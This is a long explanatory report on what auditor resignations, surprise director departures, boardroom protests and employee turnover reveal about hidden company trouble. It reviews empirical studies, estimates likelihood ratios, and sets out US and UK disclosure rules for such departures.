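Companies may also dismiss an auditor for refusing to approve their accounts, then look for one who will give a more favourable opinion. Researchers call this "opinion shopping". A 1991 paper by Keasey and Watson found some support for the idea among small British companies, according to *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*. An outsider who counted only resignations would miss any cases in which an auditor was dismissed for objecting.

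A company must file a Form 8-K when its auditor leaves, even if it has not yet chosen a new one. Separate filings for the departure and the appointment therefore suggest that the company was not ready for the change, however it labels the departure. When American Electric Power replaced Deloitte with PricewaterhouseCoopers in July 2016, it had already invited several firms to compete for the work, so it announced the departure and the appointment together. Abakan reported in June 2015 that its auditor had resigned, stating that there had been no disagreements, and named a new one only a month later.

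In a 2008 doctoral thesis summarised in *Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk*, Lynch found no significant share price reaction when a company announced its auditor's departure and the new auditor's appointment in one filing. When the company announced them in separate filings, the average abnormal return on the date of the first was −2.28 percent, and the price recovered only slightly when the company named the new auditor.

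| What the company reported in the first of two filings | Abnormal return on that date |
|---|---|
| The auditor resigned | −2.86% |
| The auditor declined to stand for reappointment | −2.04% |
| The company dismissed the auditor | −1.06% |

*Auditor Change Disclosures as Signals of Earnings Management and Risk* then tests whether these companies were in worse condition. It covers 3,186 auditor changes from 2000 to 2016, including 724 reported resignations and 944 changes with two filings. Half of the companies that filed twice took more than two weeks to engage a new auditor, and a quarter took more than 43 days. The study uses two standard scores, which estimate from a company's accounts how likely it is to have manipulated its profits and how likely it is to go bankrupt. Companies scored significantly worse on both only when the auditor had resigned and the company had also needed two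 filings.

The scores are a rough guide. The manipulation score put more than half of the companies in the high-risk group, so it clearly flags many honest ones. Both scores also describe the year before the auditor left, so they are evidence of what the auditor could have seen, not of what happened later. Still, the result is useful to outsiders because it does not depend on anyone's explanation. A company can call a resignation a dismissal or deny any disagreement, but it cannot easily hide that it went six weeks without an auditor.

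### Abrupt departures

The date of a departure is also public. In *Timing of auditor terminations and client firm risk*, Her, Howard and Son (2019) studied auditor changes from 2003 to 2014. They called a change "planned" if it came after the auditor had signed its report and before the shareholders' meeting, and "abrupt" if it came at any other time. The planned period is a natural time to change because the year's audit is finished.

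Companies that changed auditors abruptly were riskier to begin with than those that changed in the normal season, and the abrupt changes were more likely to be resignations. In the following year, these companies were also more likely to have weak internal controls and to lose their stock-market listing, and their operating results were worse. The comparison does not include companies that kept their auditor.

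Timing also helps to identify troubling dismissals. An auditor's contract usually covers a whole year, so a company that dismisses its auditor halfway through is reversing its earlier choice. Roddel (2017), in *Investors*, describes research by Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Sustersic Stevens, who found a sharp dividing line at the end of the second quarter of a company's financial year. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that dismissals after that point carry a risk of a later restatement (a correction of already published accounts) close to the risk after a resignation.

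Auditor changes during the year-end audit look worse still. According to *Determinants and consequences of auditor switching during fiscal year‐end audit fieldwork*, restatements, critical audit opinions and poor share returns tend to follow them. Yet these companies disclosed fewer problems on Form 8-K than companies that changed auditors earlier in the year, so for them at least, the timing of the change was a better warning than the form.

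### What happened to the companies

If resigning auditors know about problems at their clients, those clients should later run into trouble more often than similar companies do. Lee's *Auditor Changes and Stock Price Crashes* found that the four largest audit firms tended to resign from clients whose shares had a high risk of crashing. Clients with a high crash risk were also more likely to dismiss a large auditor than a small one. The pattern suggests that large auditors and risky clients tend to part before a crash, though a high risk does not mean that a crash followed.

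Lai (2025), in *How quickly do auditors resign from engagements*, used a prominent Hong Kong case to study how soon an auditor resigned after its last report. The auditor dropped riskier clients sooner, and the clients it dropped became riskier afterwards. Lai warns against generalising from the small sample.

After an auditor resigns, other audit firms decide whether to take on the company, which provides a second professional judgement of it. *Auditor resignations and the market for audit services* compares 156 resignations with 375 dismissals and reports that the largest audit firms were less likely to take on a company when its previous auditor had resigned than when it had been dismissed, especially if the company was short of money. Catanach, Irving and colleagues (2011), in *An Ex Post Examination of Auditor Resignations*, followed companies after their auditors resigned. Those that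 moved to a smaller audit firm had weaker finances in the long run, survived for a shorter time and had more bad outcomes than those that a large firm accepted.

Large audit firms apparently picked the safer companies from among those whose auditors had resigned, so not every resignation can have been a sign of serious trouble. But all the companies that Catanach and colleagues followed had lost an auditor, so their results cannot show how much a resignation raises the risk of failure. To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers would need to know how often auditors resign from companies that later fail and from companies that do not.

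*Management turnover following auditor resignations* (Menon and Williams, 2008) found that chief executives and chief financial officers left more often at companies whose auditors had resigned than at companies of similar size in the same industries or at companies that had chosen to change auditors. These departures were even more common if the company had disclosed a reportable event.

The turnover among managers could mean that the auditors were right about them. But Menon and Williams argue that boards replace managers partly to restore the company's credibility, which they might do even if the auditor's suspicions were wrong. The turnover is therefore better evidence that resignations influence boards than that the auditors were right.

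A resignation can also cause some of the trouble that follows it. A company without an auditor may publish its accounts late, and a stock exchange can delist it for that. Some of the delistings that Her and colleagues found may therefore be a result of the auditor's departure rather than something the auditor foresaw. This objection applies less to their finding about poor operating results, because customers are unlikely to care much who audits a company.

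### Resignations after bad news

Sometimes the trouble comes before the resignation. A restatement greatly increases the odds that an auditor will resign, according to *Evidence on the association between financial restatements and auditor resignations*. The effect seems to come mainly from restatements that involve fraud, turn a profit into a loss, or are serious enough for a press release. Hennes, Leone and Miller (2014) found in *Determinants and Market Consequences of Auditor Dismissals after Accounting Restatements* that companies also dismiss auditors after restatements.

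An auditor that resigns after a restatement may only be reacting to public information. The resignation can still be informative, but less so than one that comes without warning. In a made-up example, auditors resign from 6 percent of companies that are hiding a serious problem and 1 percent of other companies, a likelihood ratio of 6. Among companies that have just restated their accounts, auditors resign from 30 percent of those hiding a further problem and 20 percent of the rest. The likelihood ratio for these companies is only 1.5, because the restatement alone leads many auditors to resign.

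The order of events also complicates the studies of what happens later. If a restatement leads both the auditor and the chief executive to leave, the two departures will tend to occur together even if neither affects the other. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies with similar restatements that did and did not lose their auditor. Matching companies by size and industry, as Menon and Williams did for one of their comparison groups, does not remove the problem.

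### Loan officers

Event studies cannot fully separate the effect of a resignation from that of everything else investors know about a company, but an experiment can, because the researcher decides what each person reads. In *The Effect of Auditor Dismissals and Resignations on Commercial Lending Decisions*, Schneider (2013) gave 85 commercial loan officers a description of an imaginary company that wanted a line of credit. They rated the loan's risk and then estimated the probability that they would grant it.

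Schneider wrote five versions of the questionnaire, which differed only in what they said about a change of auditor and the reason for it. Judging by the comparisons he reports, one version seems to have had no change, while in the other four the auditor had resigned or been dismissed, with or without a disagreement as the stated reason. The officers' answers did not differ significantly between a change and no change, between resignation and dismissal, or between a stated disagreement and none.

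The result is surprising, since a lender depends on a borrower's accounts and an auditor's disagreement is a reason to doubt them. The officers may have had enough other information about the company to feel they could judge it themselves. The experiment was also too small to rule out that a disagreement made many of them somewhat more cautious. If Schneider divided the officers evenly, about 17 read each version, and a comparison between groups of that size reliably detects a difference only if it is at least about as large as the standard deviation of the officers' answers.

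Lenders, who have money at stake, sometimes respond to an auditor's resignation. EY resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro in October 2024, after telling the board's audit committee in July that it had concerns about the company's governance and openness. Intelligize's *Split with EY the Latest Bad News for Super Micro* reports that the company then agreed new terms on a loan, which gave it more time to supply audited accounts but required it to keep at least $150 million in cash. It is unclear how much EY's concerns influenced these terms, because any lender might ask for more protection when a borrower's audited accounts are late.

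## Director departures and what happened to the companies afterwards

Most studies of auditors cannot show how much a resignation raises the risk of trouble, but research on company directors comes closer. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, followed 16,497 independent directors at 2,282 US companies from 1999 to 2010. They recorded what happened to the companies after 7,154 departures and in years when no independent director left.

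### Separating surprise departures from expected ones

In an average year, 7.5 percent of the independent directors left, and 37 percent of the companies lost at least one. An outsider who took every exit as a warning would therefore have suspected all of those companies. Many of the exits had ordinary explanations. About 44 percent of the directors who left were 70 or older, and most large US companies make directors retire at around that age.

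Fahlenbrach and colleagues used a Cox proportional hazards regression to work out which departures an observer could have predicted. This statistical model estimates how much each factor multiplies a director's chance of leaving, after accounting for how long the director has served. Being over 69 multiplied the chance by 3.2, missing more than a quarter of the previous year's meetings by 2.2, and recently joining another board by 1.2. The chance was also about a quarter higher if the chief executive had left in the past year, and somewhat lower for members of the audit committee. These effects multiply, so a 72-year-old with poor attendance was about seven times as likely to leave as an otherwise similar 55-year-old who came to the meetings.

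The researchers counted a departure as a surprise if the director's modelled chance of staying another year was above 75 percent. About 30 percent of departures met this test. The threshold is arbitrary, but 50 and 80 percent gave similar results. Under a cruder test, which counts every departure before the age of 70 as a surprise, the share is 56 percent.

One version of the model uses only facts about the director. Another adds facts about the company, including its recent profits and share returns, because shareholders or managers sometimes push directors out after a bad year. The second version classifies such exits as expected, so the departures it classifies as surprises are less likely to be reactions to bad news that was already public. Both versions mostly classify the same departures as surprises.

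A surprise departure is not necessarily a protest, or even voluntary. The model doesn't account for illness, a family move or a quarrel with the chairman, so the surprises include directors who left for private reasons as well as those who disliked what they saw. China's rules allow a simpler measure that needs no model. CEIBS's *Jumping off the Sinking Ship* explains that an independent director can serve one listed company for at most two three-year terms, so anyone who leaves before six years has left early. This measure also groups together directors who left for different reasons.

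### The following 12 months

Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked for four kinds of bad event in the year after a departure:

- a restatement of the accounts that involved fraud or other irregularities
- a class-action lawsuit in which shareholders alleged fraud
- an acquisition that investors disliked
- a month in which the share price did extremely badly by the company's own standards (at least three standard deviations below its average over the previous two years)

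Surprise director departures predicted restatements, lawsuits, extreme monthly falls in the share price, and lower returns when the company announced an acquisition. Expected departures predicted none of these, and neither did all departures taken together. After a surprise departure, restatements were 0.4 percentage points more likely (the average was 1.57 percent), lawsuits were 0.9 points more likely (average 3.78 percent), and extreme monthly falls were 1.3 points more likely (average 13.8 percent). When a company that had lost a director by surprise announced an acquisition, its abnormal return over three days was 1.7 percentage points lower than for other buyers.

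In an average year, 18.8 percent of companies had at least one bad event. A surprise departure raised the chance by 3.1 or 3.3 percentage points, depending on the version of the model. The test based on age alone gave an increase of only 1.6 points, presumably because it counts many predictable exits as surprises.

Operating profit as a share of assets also fell at these companies, by about 0.7 percentage points more than at similar companies that had kept their independent directors, from the year before the departure to the second year after it. Over the 12 months after a surprise departure, their shares returned 0.26 to 0.40 percentage points a month less than those of companies with no departures, or roughly 3 to 5 percentage points less over the year, after adjusting for differences in risk and type of company.

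When the news came out, investors seem to have distinguished surprise departures from expected ones but underestimated how bad the surprises were. The researchers measured this first reaction using 361 departure announcements on Form 8-K, excluding those with other news within five days and those from the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The average or median abnormal return was between −0.4 and −0.7 percent around surprise departures, and close to zero or slightly positive around expected ones. The initial loss after a surprise departure was much smaller than the loss over the following year.

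The study may understate how often trouble followed a departure. For most of the period, the researchers did not know exactly when a director left, so they used the date of the company's first annual statement to shareholders that no longer listed the director. They would not have counted a lawsuit filed in the months between the departure and that statement.

### A likelihood ratio of about 1.2

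We can estimate a likelihood ratio from these figures on real departures by dividing the odds of trouble after a surprise departure by the odds before it.

Before any news about directors, the chance of a bad event within a year is 18.8 percent, or odds of 0.188 ÷ 0.812 = 0.232. After a surprise departure, the chance is about 3.2 points higher, at 22 percent, or odds of 0.22 ÷ 0.78 = 0.282. The likelihood ratio is 0.282 ÷ 0.232, or about 1.2.

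The ratio of 1.22 is approximate. The 18.8 percent is an average over all companies, including the roughly 13 percent that had a surprise departure, and the 3.2 points come from a regression that holds the company's size, debts and other characteristics constant. Leaving the companies that had surprise departures out of that average lowers the ratio to about 1.18. Sampling error is a larger source of doubt and could put the ratio anywhere from about 1.1 to 1.3.

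| Event within 12 months | Average chance | Increase after a surprise departure | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement with irregularities | 1.57% | 0.4 points | 1.26 |
| Shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud | 3.78% | 0.9 points | 1.25 |
| Extreme monthly fall in the share price | 13.8% | 1.3 points | 1.11 |
| Any bad event, including a poor acquisition | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points | 1.21 to 1.23 |

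A ratio of 1.2 is small. Of 1,000 companies that lose a director by surprise, about 220 have a bad event within a year, but about 188 would have had one anyway. Applying this ratio, an outsider who thought a company had a 10 percent chance of hidden trouble should raise that estimate to about 12 percent.

The ratio is an average, however, so some departures may be much stronger evidence than others. Suppose nine in ten surprise leavers go for private reasons, and their companies have the usual 18.8 percent chance of a bad event. The tenth leaves because of something alarming, and that company has a 50 percent chance. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 18.8 + 0.1 × 50, or 21.9 percent, almost exactly what Fahlenbrach and colleagues found. The likelihood ratio for the alarmed director alone would be 4.3. An outsider who could identify that director would learn a good deal, but can't do so from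 age, tenure or the company's accounts.

Directors also could not have foreseen some of the bad events. Extreme monthly falls are by far the most common of the four, and many must come from a lost customer or a failed product that surprised the board too. The ratios are higher for restatements and lawsuits, where the underlying conduct usually happens some time before the public learns of it.

### Do directors foresee the trouble or cause it?

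Trouble may follow a surprise departure because the director saw it coming and left to protect their reputation or avoid the extra meetings that a crisis brings. In a 2009 survey of directors by Corporate Board Member and PricewaterhouseCoopers, 26 percent of those who had resigned or planned to resign cited worries about personal liability and reputation. But the departure could also have caused the trouble. A board that unexpectedly loses a good member may supervise managers less well until it finds a replacement, and may approve a foolish acquisition in the meantime. An investor deciding only whether to sell can ignore the difference, but it matters for judging whether the director had seen anything alarming, because a departure that causes trouble is no evidence of what the director knew.

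Fahlenbrach and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking at the deaths of 124 independent directors. A death removes a director from the board whether or not trouble is coming. If losing a director causes bad events, those events should also become more common after deaths. If they don't, the directors who chose to leave probably had some idea of what was coming.

The researchers first estimated that a director's death raises the chance that the company has a surprise departure by about 19 percentage points. The increase is well short of 100 points, presumably because many of the directors who died were old enough that the model predicted they would leave. The researchers then estimated the effect of surprise departures on bad events, using only the variation in surprise departures that deaths explain. This method is called instrumental variables, and the deaths are the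 instrument.

Neither the resulting estimate nor the equivalent estimate for profits was statistically distinguishable from zero. Fahlenbrach and colleagues concluded that their evidence fits better with directors leaving because they expect trouble than with departures causing it.

The test supports that conclusion only weakly. The estimated effect on bad events was 17.3 percentage points, more than five times the ordinary estimate of 3.1 points, with a standard error of 16.9. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 16 points to a rise of 50. That range includes zero, but it also includes 3.1 points, which would mean that departures cause all of the extra bad events. When the researchers used only sudden deaths, which a company cannot prepare for, the estimate fell to 3.6 points. They report this as further evidence of no effect because it was also indistinguishable from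 zero, but it is almost the same size as the association they were trying to explain.

They defend the test partly by pointing out that 108 sudden deaths of directors were enough for Nguyen and Nielsen to find a clear fall in share prices. But a price change over a few days is much easier to measure than a change in the chance of events that happen to a fifth of companies in a year. Nguyen and Nielsen's result also partly supports the rival explanation, since prices fell mainly when the dead director had been especially important to the board. Investors evidently thought that losing such a person would harm the company.

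The separate results for each type of event are more helpful. For restatements and lawsuits, the estimates based on deaths were small and negative, so there was no sign that losing a director made either more likely. Deaths did seem to make extreme monthly falls more common, though the result was significant only at the 10 percent level, and Fahlenbrach and colleagues say they cannot rule out that departures cause these falls. They had too few deaths to test acquisitions.

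*The dark side of outside directors* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2010), an earlier version of the research, makes a simpler argument. A company usually announces a restatement or faces a lawsuit months after the misconduct itself. In many cases, therefore, the misconduct took place while the director was still on the board, so the departure cannot have caused it. This is consistent with some directors having known about the misconduct, but does not prove that they did.

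The same version, which used a larger set of companies from 1989 to 2004, also tested whether companies had fired the directors who left by surprise. The researchers looked at those who joined another board in the sample within two years before or after leaving, since companies are unlikely to compete for a director whom another company has just fired. These directors had left smaller, riskier and poorly performing companies for larger and more stable ones. Their departures still predicted trouble, though not extreme monthly falls.

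Direct evidence from China suggests that directors consider risk when deciding whether to stay. A new securities law that took effect in March 2020 raised penalties 17-fold for directors of companies that misreport their finances. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022) found that more independent directors then resigned, especially from companies that already seemed more likely to misreport and from those that paid directors less. Because the law changed the penalties everywhere at once, a sudden loss of good directors at bad companies doesn't easily explain the rise in resignations. But the directors may have relied on the same warning signs in the accounts as the researchers did, in which case a careful outsider would have learned little from their exits.

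Higher penalties also mean that outsiders should infer less from each resignation. Suppose a director's pay makes the job worthwhile as long as the chance of being caught up in a scandal is below 17 percent. If the penalty rises 17-fold and the pay stays the same, the director should leave once the chance exceeds 1 percent. More directors with serious suspicions will leave, but so will many with only slight ones. Outsiders may also have more to worry about after the departures, because the replacement directors seemed less able to monitor managers, according to a University of Lausanne summary of the Chinese research.

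### Open disputes

Unlike a surprise departure, a director's resignation in protest gives outsiders a reason, but researchers have fewer of these cases to study. Marshall collected 278 resignations that followed boardroom disputes, and Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom brawls*, studied 181 from 1995 to 2006. To find them, Agrawal and Chen read about 1,100 resignations in which the director had written a letter, and they took a year to work out how to tell which arose from a dispute.

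Gerdes's *Boardroom Brawls*, a University of Alabama article about a draft of the research, reports that share prices fell significantly when these disputes became public. Prices fell more when the person who resigned was an insider, such as an executive with a seat on the board, and when the dispute concerned strategy, financing, or managers who put their own interests before those of shareholders. The companies had poor operating results for up to a year before and after the dispute, and were more likely than other companies to lose their stock-market listing in the year after the news.

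In *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, Dewally and Peck (2010) found 52 occasions between 1990 and 2003 on which the press reported that outside directors had resigned. They matched these with 52 randomly chosen cases in which a director left without a press announcement. In half of the public cases, the directors said they were busy or cited health or family reasons. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26 as conflicts and compared the three groups.

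The average abnormal return over the three days around a conflict resignation was −3.1 percent. When directors said they were leaving because they were busy, it was slightly positive but not distinguishable from zero. Directors complained of uncooperative managers in only about 12 of the 26 conflict cases. In about seven others they gave no reason, and Dewally and Peck classed these as conflicts partly because share prices tended to fall after them.

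Seven of the 26 companies in the conflict group stopped trading within six months of the director's departure, while none of the other 78 did. Two of the seven filed for bankruptcy and a third faced action by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, for overstating its revenue, although two others were taken over. Yet the average company in the conflict group beat the market by 28 percent over the same period. More than half of the group changed the chief executive or other top managers in the following year, compared with a third of the companies whose directors were busy and 4 percent of those whose directors left quietly.

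Dewally and Peck take the changes in management and the higher share prices as evidence that public criticism forces boards to act. If so, the resignations were influential as well as informative. But the rise in prices has other possible explanations. These companies' shares had trailed the market by an average of 40 percent over the 12 months before the resignation, and prices that have fallen so far sometimes recover on their own. When a company stopped trading, the researchers also used the market's return for the missing months, so a company that went bankrupt in the second month was counted as matching the market for the other four. By the end of 12 months, the group's lead over the market had shrunk to about 4 percent, which could easily be chance. The new managers are stronger evidence of influence, although some directors may have resigned because they knew changes were coming, or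 because they opposed them.

### Is a protest more informative than a quiet exit?

Share prices fell by about 3 percent around Dewally and Peck's conflict resignations and by about half a percent around the surprise departures in the larger study. This suggests that investors learn more from a protest, though company size may also explain some of the difference. The median company in the conflict group had assets of only $80 million, compared with $2 billion or more in the larger study. Investors usually know less about small companies, so almost any news about them moves the price more.

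The companies in the conflict group were also in worse condition before anyone resigned. In the year before the resignation, 54 percent of them reported a loss, compared with 38 percent of companies with busy directors and 8 percent of those with quiet exits. Their chief executives were more likely to also chair the board, and their accounts showed signs that managers had been inflating profits. Some of the seven that disappeared would probably have done so even if the director had stayed and said nothing. A fair test would compare failure rates among companies with similar accounts and share prices, some of which lost a director in protest and others quietly. Dewally and Peck made adjustments of this kind when they examined returns and changes of management, but 26 conflicts are too few to support much analysis of rare events such as bankruptcy.

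A director's public protest sometimes comes too late to tell outsiders anything new. Eckstein and Granov, in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, found that large US companies rarely disclosed a disagreement, and that when they did, the conflict was often already public. Directors who object can also be wrong, and Marchetti, Siciliano and Ventoruzzo (2017), in *Dissenting Directors*, note that dissent can be disruptive and badly motivated.

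Dewally and Peck did find one reason to think most conflicts were more than personal feuds. In the conflict cases, an average of 39 percent of a company's outside directors resigned together, about twice the share in the other two groups. The directors who left in conflict were also more likely to be finance professionals and to sit on the audit or pay committee, where they would have seen the figures that managers and auditors argue about.

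A protest by a well-placed director is probably stronger evidence than an unexplained surprise departure, because it helps outsiders pick out the alarmed tenth from the rest. But outsiders who wait for protests will miss most of the trouble. Of the roughly 160 surprise leavers whose announcements Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined, only two cited a disagreement with management, and Eckstein and Granov found that companies disclose a disagreement in about one resignation in a thousand. The extra restatements and lawsuits in the larger study must therefore have followed mainly departures for which the director gave no reason or a harmless one.

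A director can also protest first and then leave quietly. Chinese companies have to disclose when an independent director objects to a proposal, and according to the Lausanne summary, objections about financial reporting often came before a resignation. Outsiders can therefore see when a director objected before resigning, which is more informative than the resignation alone.

### What leaving does to a director's career

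Whether a director's exit is a credible warning depends partly on how leaving affects the director's career. If leaving early protected a director's reputation completely, even slightly nervous directors would leave, and outsiders would learn little from each exit.

Leaving early does not seem to protect directors completely. *Leaving before bad times* (Dou, 2017) covers directors of companies that suffered lawsuits, restatements and similar events. Those who left shortly beforehand later lost more of their other board seats than those who stayed throughout, but fewer than those who left after the news broke. The losses did not appear voluntary, so Dou attributes them to other companies, which seem to penalise directors for leaving.

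This makes it less clear why directors leave early. If staying is better for a career than leaving, concern for reputation alone can't explain the exits that Fahlenbrach and colleagues found. But directors who see trouble coming may not be able to count on keeping their seats, since shareholders often want new directors after a scandal, and leaving early is still better than leaving afterwards. Some may also be willing to lose a board seat or two to avoid the lawsuits and extra work. Those who stayed may have been better directors to begin with, in which case other companies would have valued them more anyway.

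Eckstein and Granov argue that other companies regard a director who resigns in protest as a troublemaker and avoid appointing them. If that is right, directors risk more by resigning in protest than by leaving quietly, which is another reason to take a protest more seriously.

The damage probably varies from one director to another. The directors who resigned publicly in Dewally and Peck's sample were in their mid-fifties and still working, and Dewally and Peck think they spoke out to protect their reputations. Those who left quietly were about 65 and mostly retiring. A finance expert on an audit committee may lose more by seeming to have approved dubious accounts than by seeming difficult. Protesting may then be the safest course, but only if the accounts really are dubious and the truth is likely to come out. A director with no evidence of dubious accounts would look like a troublemaker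 and gain nothing. This is close to Spence's condition for a signal to work, because protesting harms directors less when their warning is correct.

### Departures of ordinary employees

Few employees see board papers, but together they may notice a good deal. Salespeople know when orders are falling, and engineers know when a product is late. *Information Dispersion across Employees and Stock Returns* uses online CVs to track when rank-and-file staff joined and left listed US companies. Companies where more workers left and fewer joined had lower abnormal returns soon afterwards. Accounting data and surveys suggested that the workers' decisions reflected information about future profits that investors had not fully taken into account.

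The data come from LinkedIn, and *Information of employee decisions and stock returns in the Korean stock market* (2023) points out that its users are not a random sample of workers and that they report their own job histories, sometimes wrongly. Someone who loses a job may wait months before updating their profile, for example. CVs also rarely show whether someone resigned or was dismissed, so part of what looks like workers' foresight may be managers cutting staff because they expect a bad year.

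Li, Lourie and colleagues (2022), in *Employee Turnover and Firm Performance*, found a similar pattern in data from online profiles. When more employees left a company, its profitability and sales growth tended to be lower in the next quarter. The link was stronger at small and young companies, when local workers were scarce, and when the company was trying to replace the people it had lost. It disappeared where turnover was very low.

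These details suggest that the departures themselves caused some of the damage. How easily the company could replace employees should matter little if they left only because they foresaw bad results, but a great deal if the work stops when they leave. As with directors, it is hard to tell how much of the link between departures and bad results reflects what the people leaving knew.

Unlike research on boardroom disputes, studies of staff turnover count thousands of people who never say anything in public. They can show that an unusual number of departures is worth noticing, but not what any one leaver knew. They also measure the leavers' knowledge against profits and share prices, which may stay strong for years even if the company is taking serious risks with other people's safety.

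## What disclosure rules require and what companies and leavers then say

When an auditor, director or senior manager leaves, investors usually learn of it from a notice the company writes. Disclosure rules determine which departures need a notice, how quickly it must appear, and whether it must mention a dispute. Some also let the person who left reply publicly.

### Auditor changes in the United States

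When a listed US company's auditor leaves, the company must report it under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K within four business days, the form's usual deadline according to *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale. A company about to publish a quarterly or annual report can put most other news there instead. Guidance on the form (2017) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) doesn't allow this for a change of auditor, so investors don't have to search a long report for it.

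The SEC sets the contents of the notice in Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of its rules on what companies must disclose besides their accounts. The company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand for re-election or was dismissed. Cooley's *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, another law firm's checklist, advises companies to use exactly these terms rather than vaguer ones.

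The company must also disclose disagreements and "reportable events". A disagreement is a dispute over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that is serious enough for the auditor to mention in its report if the two sides fail to settle it. The company has to disclose it even if they did settle it. A reportable event needs no dispute. It occurs when the auditor tells the company one of four things:

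- the company's internal controls are too weak to produce reliable accounts
- the auditor can no longer rely on what the managers tell it
- the auditor needs to widen its investigation, and it then leaves before doing so
- the auditor has found information that may undermine accounts it has already examined, and nobody has resolved the matter

Both duties cover the last two financial years and the current one up to the day the auditor left, according to SEC guidance on Item 304. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that if the problem still affects the accounts, the company may have to disclose it again in its annual report.

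The company then has to ask its former auditor for a letter stating whether the auditor agrees with the notice. If the auditor declines to write one, the company should report that too, according to SEC guidance from 2008. This makes it riskier for the company to lie. If an auditor told a company that its managers' statements were unreliable and the company reports no such event, the auditor must endorse a false statement, contradict its former client or refuse to write. Investors would notice either of the last two. But the letter doesn't help if the auditor left over a suspicion it never raised with the company, because the notice is then accurate.

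### Directors and officers

Item 5.02 of the same form covers directors and senior officers. If a director leaves because of a disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices", the company must briefly describe the circumstances it believes caused the departure and list the director's board committees. If no disagreement caused the departure, the company only has to report that the director has left and when, as Eckstein and Granov explain.

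The company must give the director a copy of the notice. The director can then write a letter explaining what is wrong with it, which the company must file within two business days. Replying this way means publicly contradicting former colleagues.

Until August 2004, companies had to report a director's disagreement only if the director had described it in a letter and asked for it to be made public. Under the present rule, they must report any disagreement that caused the director to leave and that an executive officer knows about, even if the director wants it kept private. But the company now decides whether a disagreement caused the departure, and it has an incentive to conclude that it did not.

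Thomas Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board in 2006 after objecting strongly when it asked another director to resign over an investigation into leaks. Hewlett-Packard's Form 8-K did not mention the dispute, and the SEC brought proceedings against the company. SEC guidance from April 2008 cites the case and confirms that a dispute over how a board treats one of its members counts as a disagreement about the company's policies or practices.

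A company does not need to file a Form 8-K when its board decides not to nominate a director for another term, according to other SEC guidance from 2008. It must file one only if the director responds by resigning or refusing to stand for re-election. A director who has argued with the chief executive may therefore serve out the term and leave without the company filing a notice, although shareholders can see that the name is missing from the next list of candidates.

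Companies have to disclose less when an officer leaves than when a director does. If a chief executive, chief financial officer or chief accounting officer leaves, the company must report the departure and its date, but the form does not require it to disclose a disagreement. This is odd, because a finance chief who quits over false accounts has usually seen more of them than a director has. Eckstein and Granov want the same rules for officers and directors. The duty for officers is broader in one respect, because SEC guidance treats an officer as terminated if the company removes so many duties that the person no longer does the job.

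Some officers are covered only because of their pay. Latham & Watkins' *Desktop Reference* (2026) defines "named executive officers" as those whose pay the company most recently had to disclose. A company typically has five or more. On 13 November 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed cutting that number to two in most cases, the chief executive and the chief financial officer. Fewer departures would require a Form 8-K, although Morrison Foerster notes in *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) that companies may still have business or legal reasons to announce important ones.

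The proposal is not final, and the current rules remain in force. If the SEC adopts it in 2027, most companies would not have to follow the new pay rules until 2029. The change would not narrow the duty to report directors' disagreements, a duty that doesn't depend on anyone's pay.

The auditor rules could also change. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, the SEC's chairman says he has ordered a review of the whole regulation, which includes Item 304. By May 2026, SEC staff were "well underway" in exploring amendments, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Atkins wants companies to disclose only what is material, meaning what a reasonable investor would consider important. That would presumably give companies more discretion over what to leave out.

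### The auditor's own statement in the UK

In the UK, the auditor has to explain why it left. An auditor of a "public interest entity", a category made up mainly of listed companies, banks and insurers, must write an explanation called a section 519 statement whenever it leaves office. Other auditors must write one if they resign during their term, unless their reason is on a list of exemptions, such as the company no longer needing an audit. *Auditor resignations: your responsibilities* (2026), a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, sets out these rules.

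A departing auditor's statement must give the reasons for leaving and any matters that shareholders or creditors ought to know about. If there are such matters, the auditor must send a copy to Companies House, the UK's public register of companies, where another audit firm can read it before taking on the client.

ICAEW's complaints suggest that many auditors do this badly. Some statements it has received use standard wording instead of giving real reasons, and others give too little detail about matters relevant to shareholders and creditors. It has also seen more cases of audit firms filing statements at Companies House late or not at all. Some firms never resubmitted a statement after it was rejected for a formal error. ICAEW gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common these problems are.

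Some statements are vague for legal reasons. British law forbids "tipping off" people suspected of money laundering, so an auditor that has reported a client to the authorities must be careful what it writes. Auditors with the most serious suspicions may therefore write the least informative statements.

### Four disputes in nine years

To study what large US companies report when people leave, Eckstein and Granov collected 54,404 Form 8-K notices that current members of the S&P 500 index filed from 2016 to 2024. Of these, 3,825 concerned the departure of a director or senior executive, and only four of those disclosed a disagreement.

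The four cases involved 12 directors. Six left the pipeline company Williams in 2016 after failing to remove its chief executive. Four left Bio-Rad, which makes laboratory equipment, in 2017 over executive appointments and the company's governance. Dominique Mielle left PG&E, a California utility, in 2020 because she disagreed with how it was carrying out the state governor's reform plan and with its decision to keep a consulting firm. Steven Shulman left the pharmacy chain Walgreens in 2022. Its board had decided he was not independent, which kept him out of several meetings, and he felt he could no longer do his duty to shareholders.

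Four in 3,825 is about one in a thousand, but this understates how often directors' disputes become public. Counting the 12 people brings the rate to about three in a thousand if each of the other notices concerned one person. The total also includes executives, whose disagreements companies don't have to disclose, and the sample leaves out companies that have dropped out of the index, some because they failed. Earlier studies found higher rates. Eckstein and Granov report that companies disclosed disagreements in about 1.6 percent of the independent directors' resignations that Bar-Hava and co-authors collected for 2004 to 2012. They also estimate a rate of about 5 percent from Marshall's 278 disputes, but they divide 13 years of disputes by six years of resignations, so the true figure must be lower.

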